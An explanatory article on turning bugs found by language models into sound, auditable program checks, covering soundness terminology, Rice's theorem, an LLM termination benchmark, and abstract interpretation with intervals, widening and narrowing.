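# Turning bugs found by language models into sound, auditable program checks

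## Findings, checks and what "sound" means

Static analysis uses one program to draw conclusions about another's source code without running it. Compilers, code editors and security scanners rely on it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do some of the same work, but they find bugs by recognising patterns, so a report of no bugs doesn't prove there are none. Researchers are therefore trying to turn what models find into fixed checks that anyone can read and rerun, and that in some cases provably never miss an error of a given kind. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes several early hybrids. In one of them, IRIS, conventional analysis collects the places where untrusted data might enter a program or do damage, and a language model works out which places really pose these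 risks.

A static analyser parses the source text and builds structures that are easier to reason about, such as a control-flow graph, which maps the orders in which statements can execute. Dynamic analysis instead runs the program and records what happens, so it covers only those runs. In *Fuzzing*, a lecture for a university security course, Kim (2026) gives the example of a program that crashes only if its first four input bytes take one particular value. Random testing needs around four billion attempts to hit that value. Static analysis can cover all the inputs together, but it works with approximations of what the program does.

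A *finding* is a report of a bug at a particular place in a program. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, a 2019 article on the company's tools, describes one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where a pointer set on line 2778 of a file could be null when line 2780 uses it. The null value came from several function calls down, and the full explanation took 61 steps. An *analyser* is the engine that runs checkers or computes facts about a program without executing it. Infer, the analyser that produced the OpenSSL finding, summarises what each function requires and what it can return, and uses that summary wherever other code calls the function.

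A *checker* is a fixed program or query that looks for one kind of bug in any code. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), a paper by the makers of the commercial bug-finder Coverity, describes a checker for locks, which programs use to keep two threads from changing the same data at once. A program must release every lock it acquires, so the checker reports a `lock()` with no matching `unlock()`, or two `lock()` calls in a row. A checker, unlike a single finding, remains useful after the bug is fixed because it can also check code written later. One Coverity checker, which an engineer wrote as a quick exercise to learn the system, found a line in the X Window System, the graphics layer of Unix machines, where a programmer had typed `geteuid == 0` instead of `geteuid() == 0`. The first form compares the function's address with zero, so it is never true, and the mistake let any local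 user take full control of the machine.

A *proof* is an argument that no execution of a program has an error of the stated kind. A person or a machine can check each of its steps.

### An eight-element array

Here is a small C function with a bug in it:

```c
int table[8];

void put(int i, int v) {
    if (i < 8)
        table[i] = v;
}
```

The valid positions in the table are 0 to 7. The test keeps out 8 and above, but `i` is a signed integer, so it can also be negative. The call `put(-1, 5)` passes the test, since −1 is less than 8, and attempts a write just before the start of the array. SEI's *ARR30-C. Do not form or use out-of-bounds pointers or array subscripts*, a rule in a secure-coding standard for C, opens with almost the same function and a table of 100. C leaves the behaviour of such a write undefined. On some machines the address calculation alone stops the program, while on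 others the program continues and changes an unrelated object. The mistake is common enough to have an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of weaknesses, *CWE-839*, "Numeric Range Comparison Without Minimum Check".

Suppose a checker reports any array write that has no earlier comparison of the index with a bound. On `put`, it finds a comparison and raises no warning. Another analyser tracks the full range of values `i` can have. On entry, `i` can be any 32-bit integer, and after the test it can be anything from −2,147,483,648 to 7. The legal range is 0 to 7, so the analyser warns because `i` could be negative.

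SEI suggests either adding a test for `i >= 0` or declaring the index with an unsigned type, which has no negative values. Either repair narrows the index's range at the write to 0 to 7, and the analyser stops warning. The pattern rule raises no warning before or after the repair, so only the analyser's lack of a warning is evidence that this bug is fixed.

A *miss* is a real error that a check does not report, like the pattern rule's failure on `put`. A *false alarm* is a warning about an error that no execution can trigger. If the whole program calls the function only once, as `put(3, 0)`, then an analyser that looks at `put` on its own still warns, although no run of that program ever writes outside the table. (A careful programmer might add the lower bound anyway, which is one reason people argue about what counts as a false alarm.)

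A check is *sound* if, under stated assumptions, it warns about every program that has an error of the stated kind. It is *precise* if it raises few false alarms. Kim gives the usual measure of precision, TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of true reports and FP the number of false ones. A tool can easily be sound by warning about every line of every program, or avoid false alarms by never warning. Rice's theorem, a result about what computers can decide, implies that no tool can be both sound and free of false alarms for every program.

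Because that definition covers only errors "of the stated kind", a sound tool may not catch everything a rule forbids. SEI lists how nineteen tools handle its rule. It says that Astrée, an analyser for C, detects all out-of-bounds array accesses and proves their absence, but it still marks the rule as only partly covered. The rule also forbids creating an invalid pointer that the program never uses, and Astrée may not report those. By contrast, MathWorks warns in *CERT C++: ARR30-C* that a default run of its Polyspace Bug Finder might not flag an out-of-bounds access when the inputs are unknown and only some of them cause the error, which is the situation in `put`. A stricter mode exists for such cases, but the user has to know to turn it on.

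### Two opposite uses of one word

The first session of the University of Maryland's *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools* (2005) was on soundness, and its two papers used the word in opposite senses. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues call a tool sound if it misses no errors of some class. Patrice Godefroid of Bell Laboratories wanted "sound bugs", which Reid explains in *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)* are bugs that can actually occur, as opposed to false alarms.

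"Sound" still has two meanings. In spring 2026, Kim taught that an algorithm is sound if every bug it reports is real, and complete if it reports every real bug. Smaragdakis (2016) says that "sound" typically means warning only of true bugs in dynamic analysis, but means catching all of them in static analysis.

Both uses come from logic, where a system is sound if it proves only true statements. What differs is the statement. A verifier's output amounts to "this program has no such error", and if that output is always true, there are no misses. A bug-finder's output is "this program has an error here", and if that is always true, there are no false alarms. Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva set out the same contrast between two program logics. Write $P$ for a condition on the state before a program $C$ runs, $Q$ for a condition on the state afterwards, and $[\![C]\!](\sigma)$ for the states that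 $C$ can reach from a starting state $\sigma$. Hoare logic, the classical system for proving programs correct, requires

$$\forall \sigma \models P.\ \forall \tau \in [\![C]\!](\sigma).\ \tau \models Q$$

so every run that starts in $P$ ends in $Q$, and no bad run escapes. Incorrectness logic, which exists for proving that bugs are real, turns the requirement round:

$$\forall \tau \models Q.\ \exists \sigma \models P.\ \tau \in [\![C]\!](\sigma)$$

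Every state in $Q$ is one that the program can reach from $P$. If $Q$ describes a crash, some input causes it.

"Complete" is used even less consistently. The Facebook engineers use "completeness" for a theorem that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of their detector of data races (clashes between threads over the same data) reports only true positives. Kim would call this soundness. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a third scheme in its rules for evaluating analysers, the *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*. There a "finding" is any definite answer about a place in the code, including the answer that the place is safe. "Sound" means that every such answer is correct, and "complete" means that there is one for every place. A tool can therefore be sound by NIST's definition even if it gives no answer about a dangerous line.

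The verifier's sense of "sound" is the useful one for asking what a tool has established when it reports no bugs. "Precise" can then describe a tool that avoids false alarms, without confusing the two properties. "Complete" is best left to abstract interpretation, the mathematical theory of approximating what programs do. In that field, *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2023) describes a complete analysis as one that can infer certain properties whenever they hold.

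### Auditable checks

A check is auditable if someone other than its maker can read what it looks for, run it again on the same code and get the same result. Auditability depends on the inspector's access to the check, not on how many errors the check catches or misses.

The pattern rule for array writes is easy to audit. It fits on one line, and a reader can see that it accepts an upper bound without a lower one. But it misses the bug in `put`. If a vendor sold the range-tracking analyser only as a compiled program, it would still catch the bug, but the buyer could not find out how. NIST's evaluation would work without the source because it judges output. In the fifth round, a tool had to claim soundness and give definite answers for at least 60% of either the buggy places or the safe ones in some test case. One wrong answer disqualified it. In the sixth round, NIST concluded that Astrée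 and a second analyser, Frama-C with its Eva plug-in, both passed. Their output also led the evaluators to thousands of mistakes in the test suite's list of known errors.

Someone who reads a checker has not audited the engine that runs it. In the early research version of Coverity's tool, a fault in how the engine represented array references made the analysis ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. The developers took that long to notice because a fault that makes the tool miss bugs produces no output to inspect.

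### Missing bugs on purpose

Coverity's makers deliberately made their tool unsound. They wanted to find as many errors as possible without verifying that none remained, so the tool could skip anything that caused trouble, even a whole file. They did this because, they write, users ignore a tool when more than roughly 30% of its reports are false. True bugs get lost among the false reports, trust drops, and users begin to label complicated true reports as false too. The company aimed for under 20% false reports in its stable checkers and typically accepted missing some bugs to achieve this. For many years it dropped its checkers for concurrency errors because too many users could not follow the explanations, although the errors were not too difficult to find.

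Whether developers act on a warning depends on more than the false alarm rate. Facebook's engineers first ran Infer overnight and assigned the results to developers. The engineers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, but developers fixed almost none of the reported bugs. When the engineers ran the same analysis during code review, developers fixed over 70% of what it reported. The company tolerates more false alarms for security and privacy bugs, because missing such a bug does more harm.

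*In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto, defended this practice. Its signatories knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that did not make unsound choices on purpose. Some language features are hard to analyse soundly. JavaScript's `eval`, for instance, runs a string as code, and the program may build that string as it runs. A sound analyser must assume that the string could do anything. Its approximations then become too coarse to give useful warnings, and the sets of possible behaviours grow too large to analyse in reasonable time. Practical analysers therefore treat `eval` as doing nothing unless they can work out the string in advance. The manifesto calls an analysis "soundy" if it covers all behaviours of most features and leaves out a few specific, well-identified ones, and it asks researchers to state those omissions openly. It also criticises the common claim that a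 tool is "sound modulo `eval`", which promises little because very few large JavaScript programs do without `eval`.

NIST's results for Astrée and Frama-C do not refute the manifesto, because NIST accepts that all analysis rests on models and assumptions and allows tools to use different ones as long as the differences are public. Smaragdakis observes that an analysis that is sound for a restricted model of a language is typically not sound for the full language. Soundness always depends on assumptions, and the dispute is about how much real code satisfies them.

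Xie and colleagues treat the choice between sound and unsound tools as a trade-off among missed errors, computing time and the user's time. They predicted that unsound tools would come first in almost every field, and that sound ones would follow where soundness took little extra time or where a single miss could be catastrophic. They also expected most sound systems to need some annotations from the user, because a little extra information can turn an undecidable problem into an easy one. This framing seems right, since a soundy tool that people read is better for a phone app than a sound one they switch off, but the balance is different for a flight controller, where a miss could be catastrophic. Even when a soundy analyser and a language model reading the same code both miss bugs, the analyser has the advantage that its makers can write down what it leaves out.

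### Five degrees of guarantee

The methods that start from a language model's reading of code differ in what a clean result entitles anyone to believe. From weakest to strongest, with `put` as the test:

1. A verdict. The model reads the function and answers that it contains no bug. The answer may well be right, but it excludes nothing, and a second run may give a different one.
2. A checker. The model, having found one unchecked index, writes a rule for finding others. People can read the rule and rerun it. A clean result means that the pattern does not occur, which for the rule about array writes was no help at all.
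3. A conditional guarantee. A sound analyser does the work, but takes some facts on trust from a specification, perhaps one that a model wrote. If the specification states that a certain input function returns only 0 to 7, and the analyser accepts `put` on that basis, the result holds exactly as long as the statement is true.
4. A verified component. The model proposes a part of the analyser itself, such as the rule by which the test `i < 8` narrows the range of `i`, and a solver, a program that settles logical formulas, confirms that the rule never discards a possible value. The guarantee covers that part. The rest of the analyser needs its own justification.
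5. A proof. A proof checker confirms, step by step, that for every integer `i` the function writes only inside the table. People must still trust the checker and the wording of the theorem, along with whatever else belongs to the trusted base. For `put` as it stands above, no such proof exists, because the theorem is false. With `i >= 0` added to the test, it is true and easy to prove.

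## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it permits

It is easy to prove that the repaired `put` never writes outside its table, because its test allows only values of `i` from 0 to 7, which are the legal positions. But no algorithm can answer the same question for every program. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves the general result from which this follows.

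Rice wrote about sets of numbers. Collect every value that a program outputs, over all its inputs, and ask whether that set has some property, such as containing 0. If some programs' sets have the property and others lack it, no general method can decide the question from the program. The usual modern version concerns functions instead. Write $\varphi_p$ for the function that a program $p$ computes, which is undefined on any input where $p$ runs forever. Let $\Pi$ be a property of behaviour, meaning that two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it:

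$$\varphi_p = \varphi_q \;\Rightarrow\; (p \in \Pi \Leftrightarrow q \in \Pi)$$

Suppose also that at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it. Then no algorithm can, for every program $p$, finish and correctly answer whether $p$ has the property.

An out-of-bounds write happens during a run and need not change the program's output. Rice's theorem applies to such writes if we assume a machine that stops at one and outputs an error message, because the write then shows up in the computed function. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) extends the theorem to properties of how a program runs, such as its running time or the relations between its variables at a chosen line. This version holds for any description of behaviour that meets a few technical conditions.

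### The proof

The halting problem asks whether a given program, started on a given input, ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs. Kalhauge, in *Introduction*, a university lecture on program analysis, gives the argument in a few lines of Python. Suppose that `does_halt` were a correct algorithm for the problem:

```python
def main():
    while does_halt(main):
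        print("Running")
```

If `does_halt` returns true for `main`, the loop never ends, so `main` does not halt. If it returns false, the loop ends at once and `main` halts. Both answers are wrong, so `does_halt` cannot exist.

Now suppose that someone had a correct algorithm `writes_outside(p)`, which always finishes and answers whether a program `p` can write outside an array. To learn whether some program `a` halts on an input `x`, build the following program, where `put` is the original function with the bug:

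```c
void t(void) {
    simulate(a, x);
    put(-1, 5);
}
```

The function `simulate` carries out the steps of `a` one at a time and keeps all of `a`'s data in storage of its own, so a fault in `a` cannot make `t` write outside an array. (Like Turing's, the argument assumes a machine with unlimited memory.)

1. If `a` halts on `x`, then `simulate` returns, and `t` goes on to write just before the start of the table.
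2. If `a` runs forever on `x`, then `t` never reaches the call to `put` and never writes outside an array.
3. So `t` can write outside an array exactly when `a` halts on `x`.
4. Building `t` is only text editing, which always finishes, and nobody has to run the result. Calling `writes_outside(t)` would therefore solve the halting problem for every `a` and `x`. Since that is impossible, `writes_outside` cannot exist.

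The proof for any other property replaces the call to `put` with the behavior of some program `b`. If a program that only loops forever lacks the property, let `b` be any program that has it, and let `t` simulate `a` and then behave like `b`. Then `t` has the property exactly when `a` halts. If the looping program has the property, the same argument works for the property's opposite.

### Giving up one premise at a time

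Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that handles every program in a general-purpose language, decides a non-trivial property of the program's behaviour, gives a correct yes or no each time, and always finishes. Practical methods give up at least one of these requirements.

If a search for out-of-bounds writes doesn't have to finish, a computer can run the program on all possible inputs in rotation, a few steps at a time. The search eventually finds an input that causes such a write if one exists, and otherwise runs forever. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, is a search of this kind stopped after a limited time. No similar search can eventually confirm that every safe program is safe. If one existed, a computer could run both searches side by side and always get an answer, which Rice's theorem rules out.

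An analyser that always finishes can still be useful if it errs in only one direction. Kalhauge's example is a program that calls a function that might never return and then fires missiles. An analyser can correctly report that the program *may* fire them, which is enough for somebody who wants no launch. The builder of a missile launcher wants to know that the program *must* fire when an operator presses the button. That requires an analysis that includes only runs that can really happen, whereas a "may" analysis includes all real runs and perhaps some impossible ones.

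An analyser can also answer "don't know". *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) defines a verifier as an algorithm that takes a program and a statement about it and answers "true" or "don't know". A sound verifier answers "true" only when the statement holds.

Sound verifiers raise false alarms, and Baldan and colleagues show that these affect every kind of behaviour. For any sound verifier of a property like array safety, and any computable function, some program computes that function but doesn't get the answer "true". Any given sound verifier will therefore warn about some roundabout implementation of the repaired `put`'s behaviour, and there are infinitely many such false alarms. But an engineer can remove any one of them. Cousot and colleagues observe that if a verifier fails on a program known to be safe, adding that program as a special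 case gives a better verifier that is still sound. Every sound verifier can be improved in this way, so there is no best one.

Restricting the language can make a question decidable, but the restriction often has to be severe. Baldan and colleagues discuss programs that change their variables only by linear arithmetic and choose between branches arbitrarily, without testing anything. Karr's algorithm finds all the linear equations, such as $2x - 3y = 1$, that always hold at a given line of such a program. If the language also has tests for whether two variables are equal, no algorithm can do this, even when assignments can only set a variable to zero, copy another variable or copy it and add one, because the language can then simulate any computer. Rice showed that questions about the set of all values a program outputs remain undecidable even when every program in the language finishes,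 because a program still has infinitely many possible inputs.

Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. A compiler could accept only programs in which every write to `table[i]` is the first statement inside `if (0 <= i && i < 8)`. It can check this just by reading the file, and no program that passes can write outside the table. The rule is sound, but it raises a false alarm whenever a programmer keeps the index in range another way. Type checking works similarly. Rice's theorem permits a textual rule that accepts only safe programs, but any such rule must reject some safe programs too.

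The theorem also does not apply to a program considered on its own. Rice noted that there would be "special methods for particular functions", and the one-line proof for `put` is such a method.

A program can also be checked while it runs. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, distinguish a guard, which inspects a text in advance, from a monitor, which inspects each action just before it happens and can stop the program. To prevent out-of-bounds writes, a monitor only has to compare each index with the bounds of its array. This works for every program, but the monitor has to stop the program when an index is out of bounds, and in a flight controller that may be as bad as the write.

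### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. A computer can check any such list and always finish. It can also search for a proof by checking every possible one, shortest first, but the search never ends if no proof exists. In any sound proof system, some safe programs have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, running this search alongside a search for a bad input would decide whether any given program is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out.

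Cousot and colleagues similarly compare verifiers with analysers. In their model, an analyser takes only a program and must produce a fact about it, for example that a variable ends up between 1 and 5. By Rice's theorem, no sound analyser or verifier can establish every true fact of the kind it deals with, except in trivial cases.

Any analyser can be turned into a verifier by running it and testing whether its output implies the proposed fact. If there are only finitely many possible facts, any reasonable verifier can also be turned into an analyser by trying every fact and keeping the strongest one that passes. With infinitely many facts, there is no general way to turn a verifier into an analyser. The proof uses the facts "this program halts on input 0 within $n$ steps", one for each number $n$, along with an empty fact that is true of every program. A verifier can check any one of these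 by running the program for at most $n$ steps. An equally capable analyser would have to output the fact with the smallest correct $n$, or the empty fact if the program never halts on that input, and so would solve the halting problem.

Because of this difference, even an unreliable source of guesses can be useful. If a language model proposes $n = 1000$, the verifier runs the program for up to 1,000 steps and checks whether it has halted. A bad guess wastes a little time but can't make the verifier accept something false.

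### Language models and the checkers they write

A language model is itself a program, so the theorem applies to it. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, show that any model that answers halting questions with yes or no gets infinitely many wrong. Suppose that it made only finitely many mistakes. Then somebody could put the correct answers to those questions in a table, consult the table first and use the model for everything else. The combination would solve the halting problem. (Nobody would need to know which questions belong in the table, because the contradiction arises as soon as such a table exists.)

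Larger models, longer reasoning and a second model that reviews the first don't remove this limit, because the whole system is still an algorithm. Random sampling doesn't help either. Amer and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can decide which texts a policy forbids, every randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on some text.

They also prove a result that bears directly on generated checkers. If a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can decide from a guard's code whether the guard blocks all of them. A checker that reads source code is a guard in this sense, with buggy programs as the forbidden texts. The following checker shows why its soundness is undecidable:

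```python
def warns(p):
    return not halts_within(a, x, steps=len(p))
```

To check a program `p`, the checker runs an unrelated program `a` on an input `x` for as many steps as `p` has characters, and warns if `a` has not halted by then. This limit means the checker always finishes. If `a` never halts on `x`, the checker warns about every program and is therefore sound. If `a` halts after, say, a million steps, the checker passes every program of a million characters or more, including buggy ones, so it is unsound. Deciding whether the checker is sound would therefore decide whether `a` halts on `x`. The argument holds even for bugs that are easy to recognise, such as a call to one banned function, because the difficulty is in working out what the checker's own code does.

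This checker is contrived, but it also shows the limits of testing. A test suite of programs shorter than a million characters would reveal no misses, even though the checker is unsound.

As with programs, we can require a proof of soundness with every generated checker and reject any checker without a valid one. This rejects some sound checkers, but it accepts no unsound ones as long as the proof rules are right and the theorem describes the intended bug. A checker with a valid proof can still be useless, since one that warns about every program has a very short proof of soundness. People still have to measure false alarms separately, and they are hard to predict because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that a given non-trivial analysis handles without losing precision. However, *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) shows how to list representatives of all those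 programs' behaviours.

### Real machines are finite

The proof assumes unlimited memory, which no computer has. On a finite machine, an algorithm can decide whether a program halts on a given input by running it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it will repeat forever. However, the number of possible states makes this method impractical for most software. The eight integers in `table` take up 256 bits, which alone allow about $10^{77}$ combinations. A program with one kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible states.

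Limiting the input's length has a similar effect. Amer and colleagues point out that an exact guard exists for texts of bounded length. It could be a table with the right verdict for each text, but someone would have to work out the verdicts.

Finite problems can also be hard, for different reasons. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* continues the search Borchert and Stephan began for counterparts of Rice's theorem about Boolean circuits, which are finite networks of logic gates. Even deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1 is NP-complete, and in the worst case every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Exhaustive checking works for small pieces of code. A function of two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, which a laptop can try almost instantly.

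### Good scores on an undecidable problem

A more serious objection is that language models do well on these problems in practice. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. In each task, the model had to decide whether a C program finishes on all inputs. About two thirds of the programs do. The models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". For "does not terminate", they also had to supply a witness, a graph describing an endless run through the program. A conventional tool, UAutomizer, then checked whether that run was possible.

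The competition's scoring penalises mistakes heavily. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, a correct "does not terminate" earns 1 if the witness is valid and 0 otherwise, and "unknown" earns 0. A false "does not terminate" loses 16 points and a false "terminates" loses 32. The researchers collected 20 answers per program from each model. In the voting set-up, they drew ten of these and counted any disagreement between "terminates" and "does not terminate" as "unknown".

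| Model | Score with voting | F1 for non-termination, single answers | Valid witnesses among correct "does not terminate" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 0.49 | 27.3% |

(F1 combines the share of a model's "does not terminate" answers that are right with the share of non-terminating programs that it identifies. The maximum is 1.)

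GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind the winning tool, PROTON, and ahead of UAutomizer. Voting mattered a great deal for some of the other models. With single answers, Qwen3-32B scored only 225 and GPT-4o scored −5,145. The comparison with the tools isn't exact, because the models did not compete officially and ran on different hardware with different limits. Memorised answers probably don't explain the results, since renaming the functions and variables made no difference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

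None of this conflicts with the theorem. Mohsin and colleagues prove that a model makes infinitely many errors, but this doesn't determine how often those errors occur in the programs that people write. Amer and colleagues likewise note that their results on guards set no minimum for the average error rate. Sultan and colleagues suggest that language models do better on SV-COMP than on some other benchmarks partly because its tasks came from community contributions and resemble natural verification problems, while the other benchmarks are largely synthetic. Scores still fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads.

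The witnesses are the weak point. Even when GPT-5 correctly answered that a program would not terminate, UAutomizer rejected its witness more than half the time. The rejected graphs were all well formed but did not describe a valid endless run. The models did not have to supply any evidence for "terminates", the answer that corresponds to "no bug", so a user would have to take it on trust. PROTON's answers also require some trust, because it falls back on high-confidence checks for termination where it has no proof.

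The researchers also tried a simpler kind of evidence, in which the model states the condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever, such as $x < 0 \land y = 0$. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this condition right 87% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 80% for the graphs. On 40 programs with products and squares of variables, it was right about 77% of the time. A solver graded each condition by testing whether it was equivalent to one a person had already worked out, so the experiment doesn't give users a way to check the model's answer on a new program.

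## How abstract interpretation achieves soundness

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) sets out a general method for building sound analysers that always finish. Such an analyser goes through the program with descriptions of sets of values, such as "between 0 and 7", instead of single values. A step may add values that no real run could produce, but it must never leave out a value that a real run could produce. The range-tracking analyser that caught the bug in `put` works this way.

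### Describing sets of states

A program's state is the values of all its variables at a given moment. Each line has a set of states that the program can be in when it reaches that line. By Rice's theorem, no analyser can compute these sets exactly for every program. Abstract interpretation instead uses, for each line, a set that contains the exact one. It chooses this set from the *abstract domain*, a limited collection of sets that a computer can store and compare easily.

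Intervals are the simplest useful domain for numbers. An interval has only two bounds, either of which may be infinite. Two functions connect intervals with sets of integers. *Abstraction*, written $\alpha$, turns a set into the smallest interval that contains it, and *concretisation*, written $\gamma$, turns an interval into the set of all integers in it. For example, $\alpha(\{0,3,6\}) = [0,6]$, and $\gamma([0,6])$ contains all seven integers from 0 to 6. The round trip has added 1, 2, 4 and 5, and false alarms come from extra values like these. For every set $S$ and interval $a$,

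$$\alpha(S) \sqsubseteq a \iff S \subseteq \gamma(a)$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means that one interval lies inside another. Mathematicians call this relationship a Galois connection. It ensures that every set has one best description in the domain.

*Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2008) lists many other domains. Octagons keep bounds on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, while polyhedra keep linear inequalities among any number of variables. Congruences keep facts about remainders, such as that a variable is even.

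### One rule for each operation

A *transfer function* is the rule an analyser uses to compute the effect of one operation on its descriptions. For `i = i + 3`, the rule turns $[a,b]$ into $[a+3,b+3]$. For the test `i < 8`, the rule lowers any upper bound above 7 to 7. Where two branches of a program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains both results.

Write $f(S)$ for the set of results when the machine really carries out an operation $f$ on each member of $S$, and $f^\sharp$ for the transfer function. The transfer function is sound if, for every description $a$,

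$$f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(f^\sharp(a))$$

So if a description covers the real state before the operation, the new description covers the real state afterwards.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Synthesizing Best Abstract Transformers via Parallel Bit-Vector Optimization* that writing these rules by hand for machine arithmetic is tedious and error-prone. Their example is adding one, which turns the largest number a machine can store into the smallest. Unsigned 8-bit numbers, for instance, run from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to everything in $[250,255]$ gives 251 to 255 and also 0. The smallest sound interval is therefore $[0,255]$. A careless rule that wraps each bound separately returns $[251,0]$, which contains no numbers. An analyser takes an empty set to mean that no run gets this far, so it raises no warnings about the code that follows.

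Analysers do contain mistakes of this kind. *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) describes a sanity check in the Mopsa analyser. The check reports any assignment that turns a non-empty description into an empty one, so it would catch $[251,0]$ but not a rule that returned $[251,255]$ and omitted the zero. *Checkification* (2025), which tests an analyser's conclusions by running programs, found bugs in the code that handles loops, in third-party libraries and in abstract domains, though not in the most mature domains.

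### From sound steps to a sound analysis

Suppose that the real states before an operation $f$ form a set $S$, and that a description $a$ covers them, so $S \subseteq \gamma(a)$. Then

$$f(S) \subseteq f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(f^\sharp(a))$$

The new description covers the real states before the next operation $g$, so the same argument gives $g(f(S)) \subseteq \gamma(g^\sharp(f^\sharp(a)))$, and so on for any number of steps. The builders of an analyser therefore need to prove each rule sound only once, and the analysis of any code without loops is then sound.

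A loop needs one more idea, because its body may run any number of times. Here is a small example:

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < 100)
    i = i + 3;
assert(i == 102);
```

The assertion is true. The variable `i` takes the values 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 99. Since 99 is still below 100, the body runs once more and the loop ends with `i` at 102.

Let $X$ be the analyser's interval at the loop head, the point just before each test of `i < 100`. A run arrives there either from the start, with `i` equal to 0, or from the end of the loop body. One pass through these two routes gives

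$$F(X) = [0,0] \sqcup \big((X \sqcap (-\infty,99]) + 3\big)$$

where $\sqcap$ is the overlap of two intervals and $\sqcup$ is the smallest interval that contains both.

If $F(X) \sqsubseteq X$, then $X$ covers every value that `i` can have at the loop head. The first value, 0, is in $F(X)$ and so in $X$. Because the rules for the test and the addition are sound, if the value on one visit is in $X$, the value on the next visit is in $F(X)$ and so in $X$. Such an $X$ is an *invariant*, a fact that is true every time execution reaches a given point. When $F(X)$ equals $X$, $X$ is a *fixed point* of $F$, and the smallest fixed point is the most precise invariant this analysis can reach.

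The argument doesn't depend on where $X$ came from, so even a guess will do if the analyser then checks that $F(X) \sqsubseteq X$.

### Widening and narrowing

The obvious way to find $X$ is to start with $[0,0]$ and apply $F$ until the result stops changing. This gives $[0,3]$, then $[0,6]$, and reaches $[0,102]$ after 34 passes. With a limit of a billion instead of 100, it would take hundreds of millions of passes, and with mathematical integers and no limit, it would never stop.

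*Widening* speeds this up by extrapolating. A widening operator combines the old and new intervals into one that contains both, and it is designed so that repeated widening stops growing the interval after finitely many steps. The standard operator for intervals replaces the upper bound with +∞ if it has risen and the lower bound with −∞ if it has fallen. Otherwise it keeps the old bound, so each bound can change only once.

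Widening usually gives a looser bound than necessary, so *narrowing* applies $F$ again to tighten it. This is safe because every value that can actually occur at the loop head is either the starting value or the result of one pass through the loop from another such value. If $X$ covers all of these values, so does $F(X)$.

| Step | Interval at the loop head | What the analyser does |
|---|---|---|
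| 1 | $[0,0]$ | starts with the initial value |
| 2 | $[0,3]$ | adds the result of one pass |
| 3 | $[0,\infty)$ | widens, because the upper bound grew |
| 4 | $[0,102]$ | narrows: only values up to 99 enter the body, and adding 3 gives at most 102 |

Replacing a bound with infinity makes infinite domains usable. Cousot cites a proof that, for a given programming language, analyses that use infinite domains with widening can be strictly more precise than any based on a finite domain, and just as efficient.

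After the loop, `i < 100` is false, so the analyser keeps only the part of $[0,102]$ from 100 upwards, which is $[100,102]$. This interval includes 100 and 101, so the analyser warns that the assertion `i == 102` might fail. The warning is a false alarm, but more passes would not remove it, because $[0,102]$ is already the smallest interval that contains the values that `i` actually takes.

The analyser is missing the fact that `i` is always a multiple of 3. The congruence domain can derive this, because 0 is a multiple of 3 and adding 3 to a multiple of 3 gives another. An analyser can run both domains together and use each to refine the other's results, which is called a reduced product. The only multiple of 3 in $[100,102]$ is 102, so the warning disappears.

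### Where precision gets lost

Abstract interpretation has an exact term for an analysis that loses nothing beyond what the domain cannot express. A transfer function is *complete* if, for every set $S$,

$$\alpha(f(S)) = f^\sharp(\alpha(S))$$

The left side is the best description of the real results, and the right side is what the analyser computes. Soundness guarantees only that the right side contains the left. A transfer function is *locally complete* for a set $S$ if the two sides are equal for $S$, even if they differ for other sets.

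Adding 3 is complete for intervals, since shifting a set shifts its smallest enclosing interval by the same amount, but the exit test is not complete. At the loop head the real set is $S = \{0,3,\dots,102\}$. Only 102 passes the exit test, so the best interval for the result is $[102,102]$, but the analyser computes $[100,102]$. The test for entering the body is locally complete for $S$, because the best interval and the analyser's result are both $[0,99]$. The analysis of this program loses precision only at the exit.

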